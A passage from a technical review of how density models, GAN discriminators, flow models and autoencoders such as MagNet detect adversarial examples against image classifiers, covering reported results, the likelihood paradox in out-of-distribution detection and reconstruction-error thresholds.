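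The p-value increases with the density, so it separates attacks from clean images no better than the density does, but it lets the builder know the false positive rate in advance. The p-value is exact, as Song and colleagues treat it, only if new clean images are interchangeable with the training images. PixelCNN learned from the training images and might score them higher than new ones, which would produce extra false alarms. The p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, so the effect was small here. Computing the p-values from clean images kept out of training would avoid the problem. Deep k-NN, one of the detectors that Mizrahi and colleagues survey, computes its p-values from a stored calibration set of clean images.

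| Perturbation (ε = 8) | ResNet accuracy | Detection by p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 87% | works especially well |
| FGSM | 15% | works especially well |
| BIM | 0% | works especially well |
| DeepFool | 6% | clear but weaker signal |
| CW | 0% | clear but weaker signal |

The order follows the size of the perturbation, not how much it lowers accuracy. DeepFool and CW search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so they often use less than the full budget. CW reduced the ResNet's accuracy to zero but was still harder to detect than random noise, which lowered accuracy by only five percentage points. This agrees with the Gaussian example for an oblivious attacker.

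Uesato and colleagues repeated the test with another PixelCNN and confirmed that PGD examples at ε = 8 receive much lower densities than natural images. However, the detector detected none of the attacks that also optimised for high density. Both experiments used CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN on Fashion-MNIST, but *PixelDefend* reports no detection test on that dataset.

### Harmless noise and ordinary mistakes

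The random-noise control can be used to check how many harmless images the detector would reject. Song and colleagues report that 9,874 of 10,000 noisy test images score above 4.5 bits per dimension, compared with 175 of 10,000 clean ones. Used to detect noise, this threshold has a detection rate of 98.7% and a false positive rate of 1.75%. But the ResNet labels 87.3% of the noisy images, or 8,730, correctly. At most 126 of these fall below the threshold, so the detector would reject at least 8,604 images that the classifier gets right.

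A better density model would not solve this problem, because the low density that PixelCNN gives harmless noise is correct. Each noise value is one of 17 equally likely numbers, which takes log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits to specify. The noisy images therefore have an entropy of at least about 4.1 bits per dimension, apart from a small reduction where pixel values reach 0 or 255. No model can average fewer bits than the entropy, and the clean test images average only 3.0 bits per dimension.

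Song and colleagues use the same numbers to argue that good accuracy on clean data does not guarantee that a classifier can withstand noise. A classifier that copied the ResNet below 4.5 bits per dimension and gave random labels above that threshold would be right on about 90.6% of clean test images but only about 11% of noisy ones.

Density also poorly predicts the mistakes that classifiers make without any attack. Shao, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models*, trained PixelCNN on CIFAR-100, a 100-class dataset similar to CIFAR-10. They compared the densities of test images that a classifier labelled correctly with those of images it labelled wrongly, and the two distributions were almost indistinguishable. A rank test gave a p-value of about 0.00009, so the difference is probably real, but with thousands of images even a tiny difference can produce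 such a value.

This result weakens the covariate-shift account in one respect. If classifiers fail because they lack training data in low-density regions, they should also misclassify clean test images more often when those images are less probable. There is little sign of this in the probabilities PixelCNN assigns. PixelCNN seems to detect FGSM and BIM examples by the noise these attacks add, which is far more unusual than anything in a difficult clean image.

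### Purification as indirect evidence

Most of the results in *PixelDefend*, including all of its accuracy figures for Fashion-MNIST, concern purification. Instead of searching for the single most probable image nearby, Song and colleagues work through the input greedily, in PixelCNN's usual order, and change no pixel value by more than a limit ε_defend:

1. Take the next pixel value x and allow every value from x − ε_defend to x + ε_defend.
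2. Use PixelCNN to compute the probability of each allowed value, given the pixels already purified.
3. Replace x with the most probable allowed value and move on.

This procedure can miss the most probable image, because a probable value at one pixel may make later pixels less probable. It still worked better than a standard gradient-based optimiser, which, on ten attacked images, usually produced a less probable image than the one it started with.

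An unmodified classifier labels the purified image. Song and colleagues set ε_defend to 32 for Fashion-MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under whichever of their attacks lowered it most.

| Dataset and attack budget | ResNet alone | ResNet with purification | Best defence without purification | Best defence with purification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 8 | 0% | 83% | 76% | 85% |
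| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 25 | 0% | 74% | 63% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2 | 7% | 71% | 74% | 81% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 0% | 46% | 32% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 16 | 0% | 24% | 6% | 56% |

The best defence without purification was always a ResNet trained on BIM examples. Some of the figures in the last column also depend on attack examples. The 84% on Fashion-MNIST comes from a ResNet trained on FGSM examples, combined with a version of purification that leaves images unchanged if their probability is above a threshold. Song and colleagues used their knowledge of the attacks to choose that threshold. The best result at this budget without any attack examples was 82%, with a different classifier, VGG. Purification also lowered the ResNet's accuracy on clean images, from 93% to 88% on Fashion-MNIST and from 92% to 85% on CIFAR-10.

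If a classifier usually gets the purified image right, there must be a more probable image close to the adversarial one that the classifier labels correctly. This supports the idea that these attacks move images into regions of lower density. However, purification also smooths the image, and smoothing alone might remove the effect of an attack.

Feature squeezing, another defence that Song and colleagues tested, helps to separate these explanations because it uses no density model. It reduces the number of colours and applies a median filter. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, it brought the ResNet's accuracy to 75% under DeepFool and 78% under CW, almost the same as the 80% and 78% with purification, so these results are little evidence that the density model helps. Under BIM, however, feature squeezing left the accuracy at 0%, while purification raised it to 46%. The distribution PixelCNN learned seems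 to matter for large, carefully computed perturbations, while almost any smoothing removes the small ones.

The closest thing to a detection setting for Fashion-MNIST is the selective version's threshold of 1.8 bits per dimension. Clean test images average 2.7, so a detector with this threshold would flag a clean image with an average score. Song and colleagues chose the threshold to preserve accuracy under attack, not to limit false alarms, so we can't infer from it how well PixelCNN could separate attacked images from clean ones on this dataset.

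### Discriminator scores on four datasets

Santhanam and Grnarova tested a detection method they call "cowboy" on more datasets. For each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they trained a GAN and a simple classifier on the same clean images. They then attacked the classifier and gave the attacked images to the GAN's discriminator. The attacks included FGSM, BIM, PGD, the momentum iterative method (MIM) and the virtual adversary method (VAM). MIM is a version of BIM that carries some of the direction of earlier steps into each new step. VAM perturbs an image in the direction that most changes the classifier's predicted probabilities.

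In every combination of dataset and attack, the attacked images tended to score lower than the clean ones. Images from attacks that reduced the classifier's accuracy more also tended to score lower. This consistency is encouraging because the GAN was trained without the attacks or the classifier.

The evidence consists of plots of the score distributions, without detection rates or false positive rates. Two distributions can have clearly different averages and still overlap too much for a useful detector. On CIFAR-10, the discriminator also gave low scores to some real images, many of which contained patches and unnatural-looking artefacts. The plots do not separate successful attacks from perturbed images that failed to fool the classifier.

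Santhanam and Grnarova propose setting the threshold at the average score of some adversarial examples. If the scores are spread evenly around that average, about half of the images from the attack used to set the threshold will score above it and pass. They mention that an average that gives more weight to high scores would catch more adversarial images. A stricter threshold would also flag more clean images, and without error rates we cannot tell how many.

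It is also unclear that the discriminator's score reflects density. For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x))

where p_data is the density of real images and p_G the density of generated ones. D(x) therefore depends on the ratio of two densities. An image that is improbable under the real distribution still gets a high score if the generator is even less likely to produce it. Training gives the discriminator little reason to score a digit covered in faint speckle correctly, since such images come from neither source.

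In Santhanam and Grnarova's experiment on SVHN with FGSM, the discriminator gave attacked images lower average scores than clean ones even early in training, before the GAN could produce good images. They present this as a strength, since detection does not require a well-trained GAN. But it also suggests that the score depends on something simpler than an accurate model of the data, such as the kind of noise an untrained generator produces.

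### Cleaning with the GAN

Cowboy also cleans attacked images. It searches for a code z whose generated image G(z) is close to the input x and gets a high discriminator score, by minimising

‖G(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − log D(G(z))

The constant σ balances the two aims. This kind of search is called GAN inversion. The classifier then labels G(z) instead of x. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on attacked images before and after 5,000 cleaning steps, with its accuracy on unattacked images beside each dataset's name.

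| Attack | MNIST (97%) | Fashion-MNIST (89%) | CIFAR-10 (78%) | SVHN (87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12% → 78% | 11% → 44% | 30% → 53% | 34% → 72% |
| PGD | 2% → 81% | 7% → 48% | 6% → 53% | 13% → 60% |
| BIM | 2% → 15% | 7% → 13% | 20% → 47% | 16% → 49% |
| MIM | 3% → 45% | 8% → 32% | 21% → 43% | 15% → 48% |
| VAM | 32% → 43% | 50% → 34% | 45% → 56% | 67% → 76% |

The results vary widely. Cleaning restores most of the lost accuracy for PGD on MNIST but hardly any for BIM, although the two attacks are nearly the same method and lowered accuracy equally. Santhanam and Grnarova do not explain this difference. It may come from the attacks' settings, in which case the success against PGD is weak evidence that cleaning works against other versions of it.

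On Fashion-MNIST, cleaning lowered the accuracy under VAM from 50% to 34%, probably because the generator could not reproduce many of the clothes accurately enough for the classifier to recognize them. Accuracy after cleaning never exceeds 48% on this dataset. The published tables do not include the accuracy on cleaned versions of unattacked images, which would show how much of the remaining error comes from the GAN.

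Santhanam and Grnarova also compared cowboy with Defense-GAN, which searches for the closest generated image without using the discriminator. Adding the discriminator raised accuracy by at most 13 percentage points and in two cases not at all. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the generator, so the cleaning results are only weak evidence that the discriminator can detect adversarial examples.

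### Later tests of discriminators

The preprint *Dirty and Clean-Label attack detection using GAN discriminators* (Smutny, 2025) tests detection of tampered images in a training set, not of attacks on a finished classifier. It reports false alarms as well as detections. Smutny trained a separate GAN for each MNIST digit on 1,000 images and set the threshold at the average score of clean images of that digit. Every discriminator caught all the perturbed images once the perturbation reached 0.3, and some did so at 0.2.

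Smutny's threshold, the average clean score, flags about half of all clean images if their scores are spread evenly around that average. Smutny accepts this because a person can review the flagged training images, but it would be unacceptable in most systems that classify inputs as they arrive. When Smutny set the threshold to zero instead, the discriminators detected almost no perturbations below 0.1. The discriminator trained on 4s also gave higher scores to 1s and 9s than to 4s, which would be a serious error in a density model of 4s.

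Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2021), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, are more sceptical than Santhanam and Grnarova. They argue that the discriminator of an ordinary GAN often fails to detect adversarial perturbations. For comparison, they tested f-AnoGAN, a general anomaly detector that uses a GAN without class labels and relies partly on reconstruction. Their own detector uses a GAN whose discriminator has a second output, p_D(c | x), the probability that the image belongs to class c. The detection score adds the two outputs:

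score = log D(x) + log p_D(ĉ | x)

where ĉ is the label from the classifier under attack.

They measured the area under the ROC curve only for false positive rates below 20%. Dividing this area by 0.2 gives the average detection rate over that range, which is 10% for random guessing. The CW column combines high-confidence and low-confidence versions of the attack. FGSM used ε = 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10.

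| Detector | MNIST, CW | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, CW | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-AnoGAN, no class labels | 49–50% | 44% | 28–29% | 28% |
| Discriminator with predicted class | 96–99% | 93% | 94–95% | 91% |

Wang and colleagues counted only successful attacks, so these figures are more informative than the cowboy plots. Their results show that a GAN-based detector without class labels can do better than chance but still be of little practical use on CIFAR-10.

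The second output, p_D(c | x), is itself a classifier that learned from the same labelled images. When an attack makes the first classifier label a cat as a dog but does not fool this one, p_D(dog | x) is low and the detector flags the image. The detector then works mainly by comparing two classifiers, and its success depends on the attack not transferring between them. The much better result with the predicted class therefore does not show that the GAN had learned a better density. The main comparison reports only the sum of the two terms, so it does not show how much D(x) contributes.

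### Flow-based and energy-based models

A flow model, like PixelCNN, gives an exact density. It converts an image x into a code z(x) of the same size through a series of reversible steps. The density of the image follows from the density of the code and a correction for how much the conversion stretches or compresses space:

log p(x) = log p_z(z(x)) + log |det(∂z/∂x)|

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019) studied the flow models Glow and RealNVP in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*. Uniform noise with a budget of 8 raised RealNVP's average score from 2.9 to 5.8 bits per dimension on face photographs and from 2.7 to 4.8 on bedroom photographs. Flow models thus respond to harmless noise much as PixelCNN does.

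They also looked for the perturbation that lowers the density most. Within the same budget of 8, fifty steps of this attack raised RealNVP's score on the faces to 24.9. Changing each pixel value by at most 1 was enough to raise Glow's average on CIFAR-10 from 3.4 to 6.3. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix K, a perturbation δ of the most probable image lowers the log-density by

δᵀK⁻¹δ / 2

For a perturbation of a given Euclidean length, this drop is greatest along the direction in which the data vary least. In photographs, perturbations along such directions tend to look like fine speckle. The direction of a perturbation can therefore matter more than its size.

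Pope and colleagues attacked the density and not a classifier, so they didn't measure detection rates. Their attack also shows another weakness of a density threshold. An attacker could disrupt a system without fooling its classifier, by making changes to ordinary images that people wouldn't notice but that cause the system to reject them.

Energy-based models assign each image an unnormalised density, which is proportional to a probability density but does not add up to 1. A detector can still use it, because thresholding only requires ranking the images. A master's thesis, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), tested such a model on four datasets, including CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. The density helped detect every kind of attack to some extent, except PGD with a limit on the change to each pixel. On CIFAR-10, the density of these PGD examples rose as the limit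 increased, and they became almost undetectable.

This is the opposite of what happened with PixelCNN, even though the attack did not aim to raise the density. The likely reason lies in how the model computes it. The thesis uses a marginal density, which sums over the classes in a joint model of images and labels. In models of this type, the density is often proportional to

Σ_y exp(f_y(x))

where f_y(x) is the network's raw output for class y. If the attacked classifier uses the same outputs, an attack that greatly increases the output for a wrong class also increases the density. PixelCNN avoids this problem because it shares no parameters with the classifier.

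### Density of the classifier's features

Several detectors estimate the density of the classifier's internal features instead of the pixels, because features have fewer dimensions than images and are easier to model. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman et al., 2017), a well-known early example, applies kernel density estimation to the output of the classifier's last hidden layer. It measures how close an input's features are to those of training images of the predicted class.

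Feinman and colleagues tested feature density on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. As a control, they made a noisy version of each image, with a random perturbation of about the same Euclidean size as the attack. The attacked image typically had a lower density than both the noisy image and the clean one. A feature density can therefore remain largely normal when harmless noise is added, whereas PixelCNN's density cannot.

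The method is less reliable against stronger attacks. Carlini and Wagner found that it detected oblivious CW attacks on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the original image. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, kernel density had an average detection rate of about 94% against CW on MNIST but only 27 to 29% on CIFAR-10, using the same range of false positive rates as before. It still reached 82% against FGSM on CIFAR-10.

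Wang and colleagues also plotted the features of cat images that an attack had made the classifier label as dogs. In the early layers, these features still lay among those of clean cats, but in the layer before the output, some were very close to those of clean dogs. A strong attack changes the label by moving the final features towards those of the wrong class, so they tend to look typical of that class.

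Shao and colleagues obtained better results without using class labels in the density model. They fitted a single mixture of 1,000 Gaussians to the classifier's features on CIFAR-100. The area under the ROC curve for detecting FGSM and BIM examples ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, depending on the attack and the classifier. The same approach, with a smaller mixture, also separated correct from incorrect labels on clean images better than PixelCNN. Shao and colleagues attribute PixelCNN's weakness partly to its lack of information about the classifier.

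## What likelihood measures: tests on natural images from other datasets

PixelCNN gives noisy images low scores whether or not the noise fools a classifier. A density model can give higher scores to pictures of something else entirely than to these noisy images, although one would expect lower ones. The evidence comes from research on out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs from outside the training distribution. Researchers in this field usually call a model's density score for an image its likelihood.

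### House numbers that score as more probable than the training data

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, PixelCNN and a VAE on Fashion-MNIST and on CIFAR-10, then scored test images from the same dataset and from another dataset with images of the same size. All three models gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to Fashion-MNIST images when trained on Fashion-MNIST, and to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images when trained on CIFAR-10. RealNVP did the same. The table gives the averages for Glow in bits per dimension (lower is more probable).

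| Training set | Test images, same dataset | Other dataset | Constant image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) | 0.339 (black) | 8.686 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) | 0.589 (mid-grey) | 15.773 |

The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 is 1.075 bits per dimension. Over 3,072 values, this makes a typical SVHN house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times more probable under the model than a typical CIFAR-10 test image. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihoods, so outliers do not explain the gap. A detector that flags only images with low likelihood would therefore accept nearly every house number.

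The effect occurs in only one direction. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, and Glow trained on MNIST gave images of clothes lower likelihoods than MNIST digits. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models did not remove the effect, and stopping training early would not remove it either. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reproduced the effect on both pairs of datasets with a new VAE and a new Glow model.

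### Pixel statistics, complexity and background

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to simple pixel statistics. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic function around the average image, which they treated as the same for both datasets. They applied this to a version of Glow that stretches space by the same factor everywhere, and which also preferred SVHN. The difference in average log-density is then roughly

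E_SVHN[log p] − E_CIFAR[log p] ≈ (1/2σ²) Σ_c α_c² (V_c,CIFAR − V_c,SVHN)

The sum runs over the three colour channels. V is the variance of the pixel values, added up over all positions, α_c depends on the network's weights, and σ² is the variance of the code distribution. The channel variances are 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10, and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN. The two datasets have about the same average pixel value, but CIFAR-10 has the larger variance in every channel, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. In a check of the formula, moving pixel values closer to mid-grey raised the likelihood of both datasets.

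A broader explanation is that likelihood mostly measures how simple an image is. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) estimated an image's complexity by its size after lossless compression. They scored images from 12 datasets with Glow and PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor. Compressed size therefore accounts for 81 to 92% of the variance in log-likelihood across these datasets. For models trained on Fashion-MNIST, the correlation was weaker (−0.75 to −0.78).

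They also ran a controlled experiment with images of pure noise, averaging the pixels in blocks of increasing size, up to a single block that covered the whole image. Smoothing alone was enough to raise the likelihood of these meaningless images, which increased with block size.

Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity by subtracting the compressed size L(x), in bits per dimension, from the model's score:

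S(x) = −(1/d) log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Here d is the number of values in the image. The compressor serves as a general-purpose model of images, and S is high when the trained model needs many more bits for an image than the compressor does. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided test flags images whose log-likelihood is far above or below the average.

| Images to detect | Likelihood | Compressed size | Two-sided test | S |
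|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.414 | 0.458 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

On SVHN, constant images and noise, the file size does about as well or as badly as the likelihood, although the compressor was not trained on CIFAR-10. S is better on every row where there was room to improve. However, S gave an area of 0.618 when separating CIFAR-10's test images from its training images, where the ideal is 0.5, so part of the 0.736 for CIFAR-100 probably reflects overfitting. The results for S also depend on the compressor. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, S detected MNIST with an area of 0.997 using FLIF but only 0.493 using JPEG2000, which is no better than guessing.

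In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) attribute the problem to the background of the image. They trained PixelCNN++ on Fashion-MNIST and found a correlation of 0.85 between an image's likelihood and its share of black pixels. Images of digits have more black pixels than images of clothes, and black pixels surrounded by other black pixels are easy to predict. This is compatible with the complexity account, since an empty background also compresses well.

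Their remedy uses a second model with the same architecture, trained on copies of the images in which random values replace some of the pixels, usually 10 to 20%. This destroys much of the object's structure but leaves the general statistics of the background. The detector uses the likelihood ratio

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the density under the second model. If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels out and the ratio reflects the object. The area under the ROC curve rose from 0.089 to 0.994 for detecting MNIST with a Fashion-MNIST model, and from 0.095 to 0.930 for detecting SVHN with a CIFAR-10 model. These results are not entirely free of outside information, because Ren and colleagues tuned the second model on a further set of foreign images, such as greyed CIFAR-10 pictures.

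### High density and typical images

A point can have a high density even though the model almost never generates anything like it. In the earlier example with 784 Gaussian pixels, the image with the highest density is the one in which every pixel equals its mean. Its log-density is 392 nats, or almost 20 standard deviations, above the average for clean images. Yet clean images practically never come close to it, because some of their pixels always deviate from the mean. Clean images lie in a thin shell about σ√784 = 28σ from the mean image. This shell is the typical set, the region where the log-density is close to its average and where nearly all samples fall.

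Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that SVHN images lie closer to the centre of such a shell. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates house numbers despite giving them high likelihoods. Their test takes a batch of M images and flags it if

| (1/M) Σ −log p(xₘ) − H | > t

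where H is the average of −log p over the training images. They set the threshold t on clean validation images so that the test should flag about 1% of clean batches.

With two images per batch, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and 14% of MNIST batches for Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST. With ten images per batch, it flagged every batch in both cases. The test fails when images from another dataset have likelihoods similar to those of the training data. PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST gave pictures of letters from the NotMNIST dataset almost the same distribution of likelihoods as pictures of clothes, and the test flagged only 1% of the NotMNIST batches even with 25 images in each.

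Batch tests are also poorly suited to adversarial detection, since an attacker can submit a single adversarial image among many clean ones. The two-sided test in the table above applies the same idea to single images. It detected SVHN much better than plain likelihood did, but it did worse on faces, whose scores lie near the average for CIFAR-10.

### The choice of coordinates

The explanations so far leave open whether a better model would solve the problem. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that even knowing the density exactly would not be enough. Density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data, so changing the coordinates can change which points have low density.

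A single pixel is enough to illustrate this. Suppose that its brightness x is uniform between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere and no value is unusual. Now suppose that the file stores u = √x instead, which contains the same information. The density becomes

p(u) = p(x) · |dx/du| = 2u

A pixel with x = 0.04 now has a density of 0.4, and one with x = 0.81 has a density of 1.8. A threshold at 0.5 would flag the dark pixel only because of how the file stores brightness. For any continuous distribution, some choice of coordinates gives every possible point the same density, so a threshold detects nothing. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that anomaly detection by density relies on strong assumptions that researchers usually leave unstated.

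The argument applies less directly to the PixelCNN in *PixelDefend*, which assigns a probability to each exact combination of pixel values, each value being one of 256 levels. Renaming the levels does not change these probabilities, but they still depend on how finely the image format divides dark and bright tones, which has nothing to do with whether an image is genuine.

### What this means for adversarial examples

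The bias towards simple images helps a detector catch standard attacks such as FGSM and BIM, which add fine speckle that makes an image more complex and lowers its likelihood. The same bias hides changes that make an image smoother or greyer. Song and colleagues noted from their own experiments that PixelCNN is "only sensitive in one direction", because it readily detects perturbations that lower the probability but not those that raise it.

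In their purification results, for example, the p-value test could barely distinguish purified DeepFool and CW images from clean ones, yet the ResNet still mislabelled about a fifth of the purified images. A threshold that flags 5% of clean images would flag only slightly more of the purified ones, so most of the mislabelled images would pass. Purification itself causes some of these mistakes, but they still show that an image with an ordinary density can easily be mislabelled.

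Image complexity also affects how well a detector works. A picture of a plane against a clear sky has a high likelihood, so even after an attack adds noise, it may still have a higher likelihood than a clean picture of a busy street.

If PixelCNN detects attacks mainly through image complexity, an image's compressed file size might detect them nearly as well. *PixelDefend* does not report this comparison, which would show how much the learned distribution contributes to detection.

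The main experiments on likelihood ratios, typicality and compressed size all used images from other datasets, not adversarial examples, so they give no detection rates for attacks and their results may not carry over. Ren and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell clean Fashion-MNIST images from randomly perturbed ones and used it to detect MNIST images. The area under the ROC curve was 0.455, slightly worse than guessing. They suggest that features that help detect perturbations may not help detect images from other datasets, and the reverse could also be true.

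Subtracting the compressed size might even make standard attacks harder to detect. Noise that adds 1.5 bits per dimension to both the model's score and the compressed size leaves S unchanged. S still detected pure noise perfectly, with an area of 1.000, but an adversarial perturbation is far smaller. A two-sided threshold would not stop an attacker who keeps the input's density within the usual range, as in the Gaussian example.

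### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now call this problem the "likelihood paradox" and have not resolved it. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) finds the same preference for simple images across many architectures and within CIFAR-10 itself, where the test images with the highest density tend to have smooth backgrounds and large uniform areas. Models still gave simpler images higher density when trained only on the 10% of training images with the lowest density, or on a single image, so an abundance of simple images in the training data cannot fully explain the preference.

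Better generative models are not reliably better at detecting images from other datasets. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) compared RealNVP models of various sizes trained on faces and found little association between a model's quality and its ability to detect CIFAR-10 images. A Diffusion Transformer, a newer kind of model, could also fail badly. The paper concludes that generative models are "not a principled solution" to the problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) had found that image complexity strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models. According to *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), generative models still do worse at this task than dedicated discriminative ones.

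Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, still uses the likelihood but first adds noise to each image, adding more the less the image resembles a stored set of images from the training distribution. This lowers the likelihood of images from outside that distribution. The correction worked even when the flow model received only meaningless noise in place of the image, which suggests that much of the method's success comes from the comparison with the stored images rather than from the density model.

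Other work uses information that the likelihood discards. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the earlier corrections for basing each decision on only one or a few numbers. Its method uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that combines simple distributions through sums and products, and keeps the response of each node. Like the typicality test, the method tests inputs in batches.

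Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, test one image at a time, using a flow model to convert it into a code that should look like independent Gaussian noise if the image comes from the training distribution. The Gaussian density of a code depends only on the sum of its squared values, so a code can have an ordinary density and still contain patterns that random noise would not. Their method tests directly for such patterns, with strict control of the false positive rate. They report no bias towards simple images in tests on standard benchmarks and synthetic perturbations. A perturbation computed to fool a classifier may leave different traces in the code, so these results do not show that the method would detect adversarial examples.

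## Experiments that threshold reconstruction error

Detectors can also threshold reconstruction error, the difference between an input and its reconstruction, on the assumption that a model trained on clean images will reconstruct typical images well and others poorly. This avoids computing a density, but a small perturbation can leave an error that is too small to detect.

### Why small perturbations leave small residuals

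Let R(x) be the reconstruction of a clean image x, and let r = x − R(x) be the part that the model fails to rebuild. Suppose that an attacker adds a perturbation δ and that the model removes it completely, so the reconstruction is still R(x). The squared reconstruction error is then

‖x + δ − R(x)‖² = ‖r‖² + 2 r·δ + ‖δ‖²

An oblivious attacker chooses the signs of δ without regard to r, so the middle term is usually small and the perturbation adds about ‖δ‖² to the squared error. As in the Gaussian example, a perturbation one third as large adds only one ninth as much.

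Suppose a model's root-mean-square error on a typical clean image is 0.1 per pixel value, and 5% of clean images have an error above 0.15. A threshold of 0.15 then gives a false positive rate of 5%. The table shows what happens to the typical image if the attack changes every pixel value by ε.

| ε | Error after the attack | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | no |
| 8/255 | 0.105 | no |
| 0.1 | 0.141 | no |
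| 0.3 | 0.316 | yes |

On MNIST, most pixels are already 0 and cannot become darker, which roughly halves the added squared error. The error at ε = 0.3 would still be about 0.23, well above the threshold. At the values of ε usual for the other datasets, the perturbation adds too little error to distinguish it from the ordinary variation between clean images.

The example also assumes that none of the perturbation reappears in the reconstruction. If half of it does, the added squared error falls to a quarter. A model with a very short code cannot copy much noise, but it also loses details of clean images, so the builder must raise the threshold. A model with a longer code rebuilds clean images more accurately but copies more of the noise, and a model that copied every input exactly would detect nothing.

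An adaptive attacker can make the middle term negative by moving pixels towards their reconstructed values, which can reduce the error below that of the clean image.

### MagNet's autoencoders

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) tested this kind of detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used autoencoders, which resemble VAEs but turn each image into a single code instead of a distribution over codes. They trained the autoencoders only on clean images and set each threshold on clean validation images to keep the false positive rate below a chosen limit.

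MagNet can measure reconstruction error either as the sum of the absolute differences between pixels, which suits small changes spread over the whole image, or as the Euclidean distance, which gives more weight to large changes in a few pixels. It flags an image if any of its detectors flags it.

If no detector flags the image, MagNet passes it to another autoencoder, the "reformer", and the classifier labels the rebuilt image. This is a form of purification. The detectors are meant to catch large perturbations, and the reformer to remove the small ones they miss.

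Meng and Chen report that MagNet was more than 99% accurate against nine of the ten oblivious attacks they tried on MNIST. They count a decision as correct if MagNet either rejects the adversarial image or labels it correctly, so this figure is not a detection rate. MagNet could reach 99% accuracy with a detector that caught nothing if the reformer removed the perturbations.

Meng and Chen acknowledge that reconstruction error alone was less effective at detecting adversarial examples when the error was small. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) concludes that measuring this error alone works only for large perturbations. The design of the autoencoders may contribute to this weakness. The CIFAR-10 autoencoder consists of three small convolutional layers that never reduce the image's resolution, so little prevents it from copying fine noise.

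MagNet is also weak against some oblivious attacks that Meng and Chen did not test. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet is less effective on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against EAD, an attack that limits the sum of the absolute changes to the pixels. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) is about this weakness.

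Meng and Chen also considered attackers who know about MagNet. When they aimed the CW attack at the classifier and reformer together, every adversarial example fooled the reformer. They then trained several autoencoders, penalizing similarity between them, and picked one at random for each use. An attacker who knew everything except the autoencoders' parameters reduced accuracy only to 80%. This protection depends on adversarial examples for one autoencoder not transferring to the others.

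### Comparing predictions before and after reconstruction

To catch perturbations that leave a small residual, Meng and Chen added a detector that consults the classifier. It compares the class probabilities P that the classifier gives the input with the probabilities Q that it gives the reconstruction, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

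The divergence is zero when the two predictions are the same. Reconstruction barely changes a clean image, so the prediction should stay about the same. If reconstruction removes the noise from an adversarial image, the prediction can change completely even though the pixels barely change. When the classifier is almost certain of both predictions, the divergence can be too small to be useful, so Meng and Chen divide the classifier's raw outputs by a constant greater than 1 to make the probabilities less extreme. They found this detector more sensitive to powerful attacks than the one based on reconstruction error.

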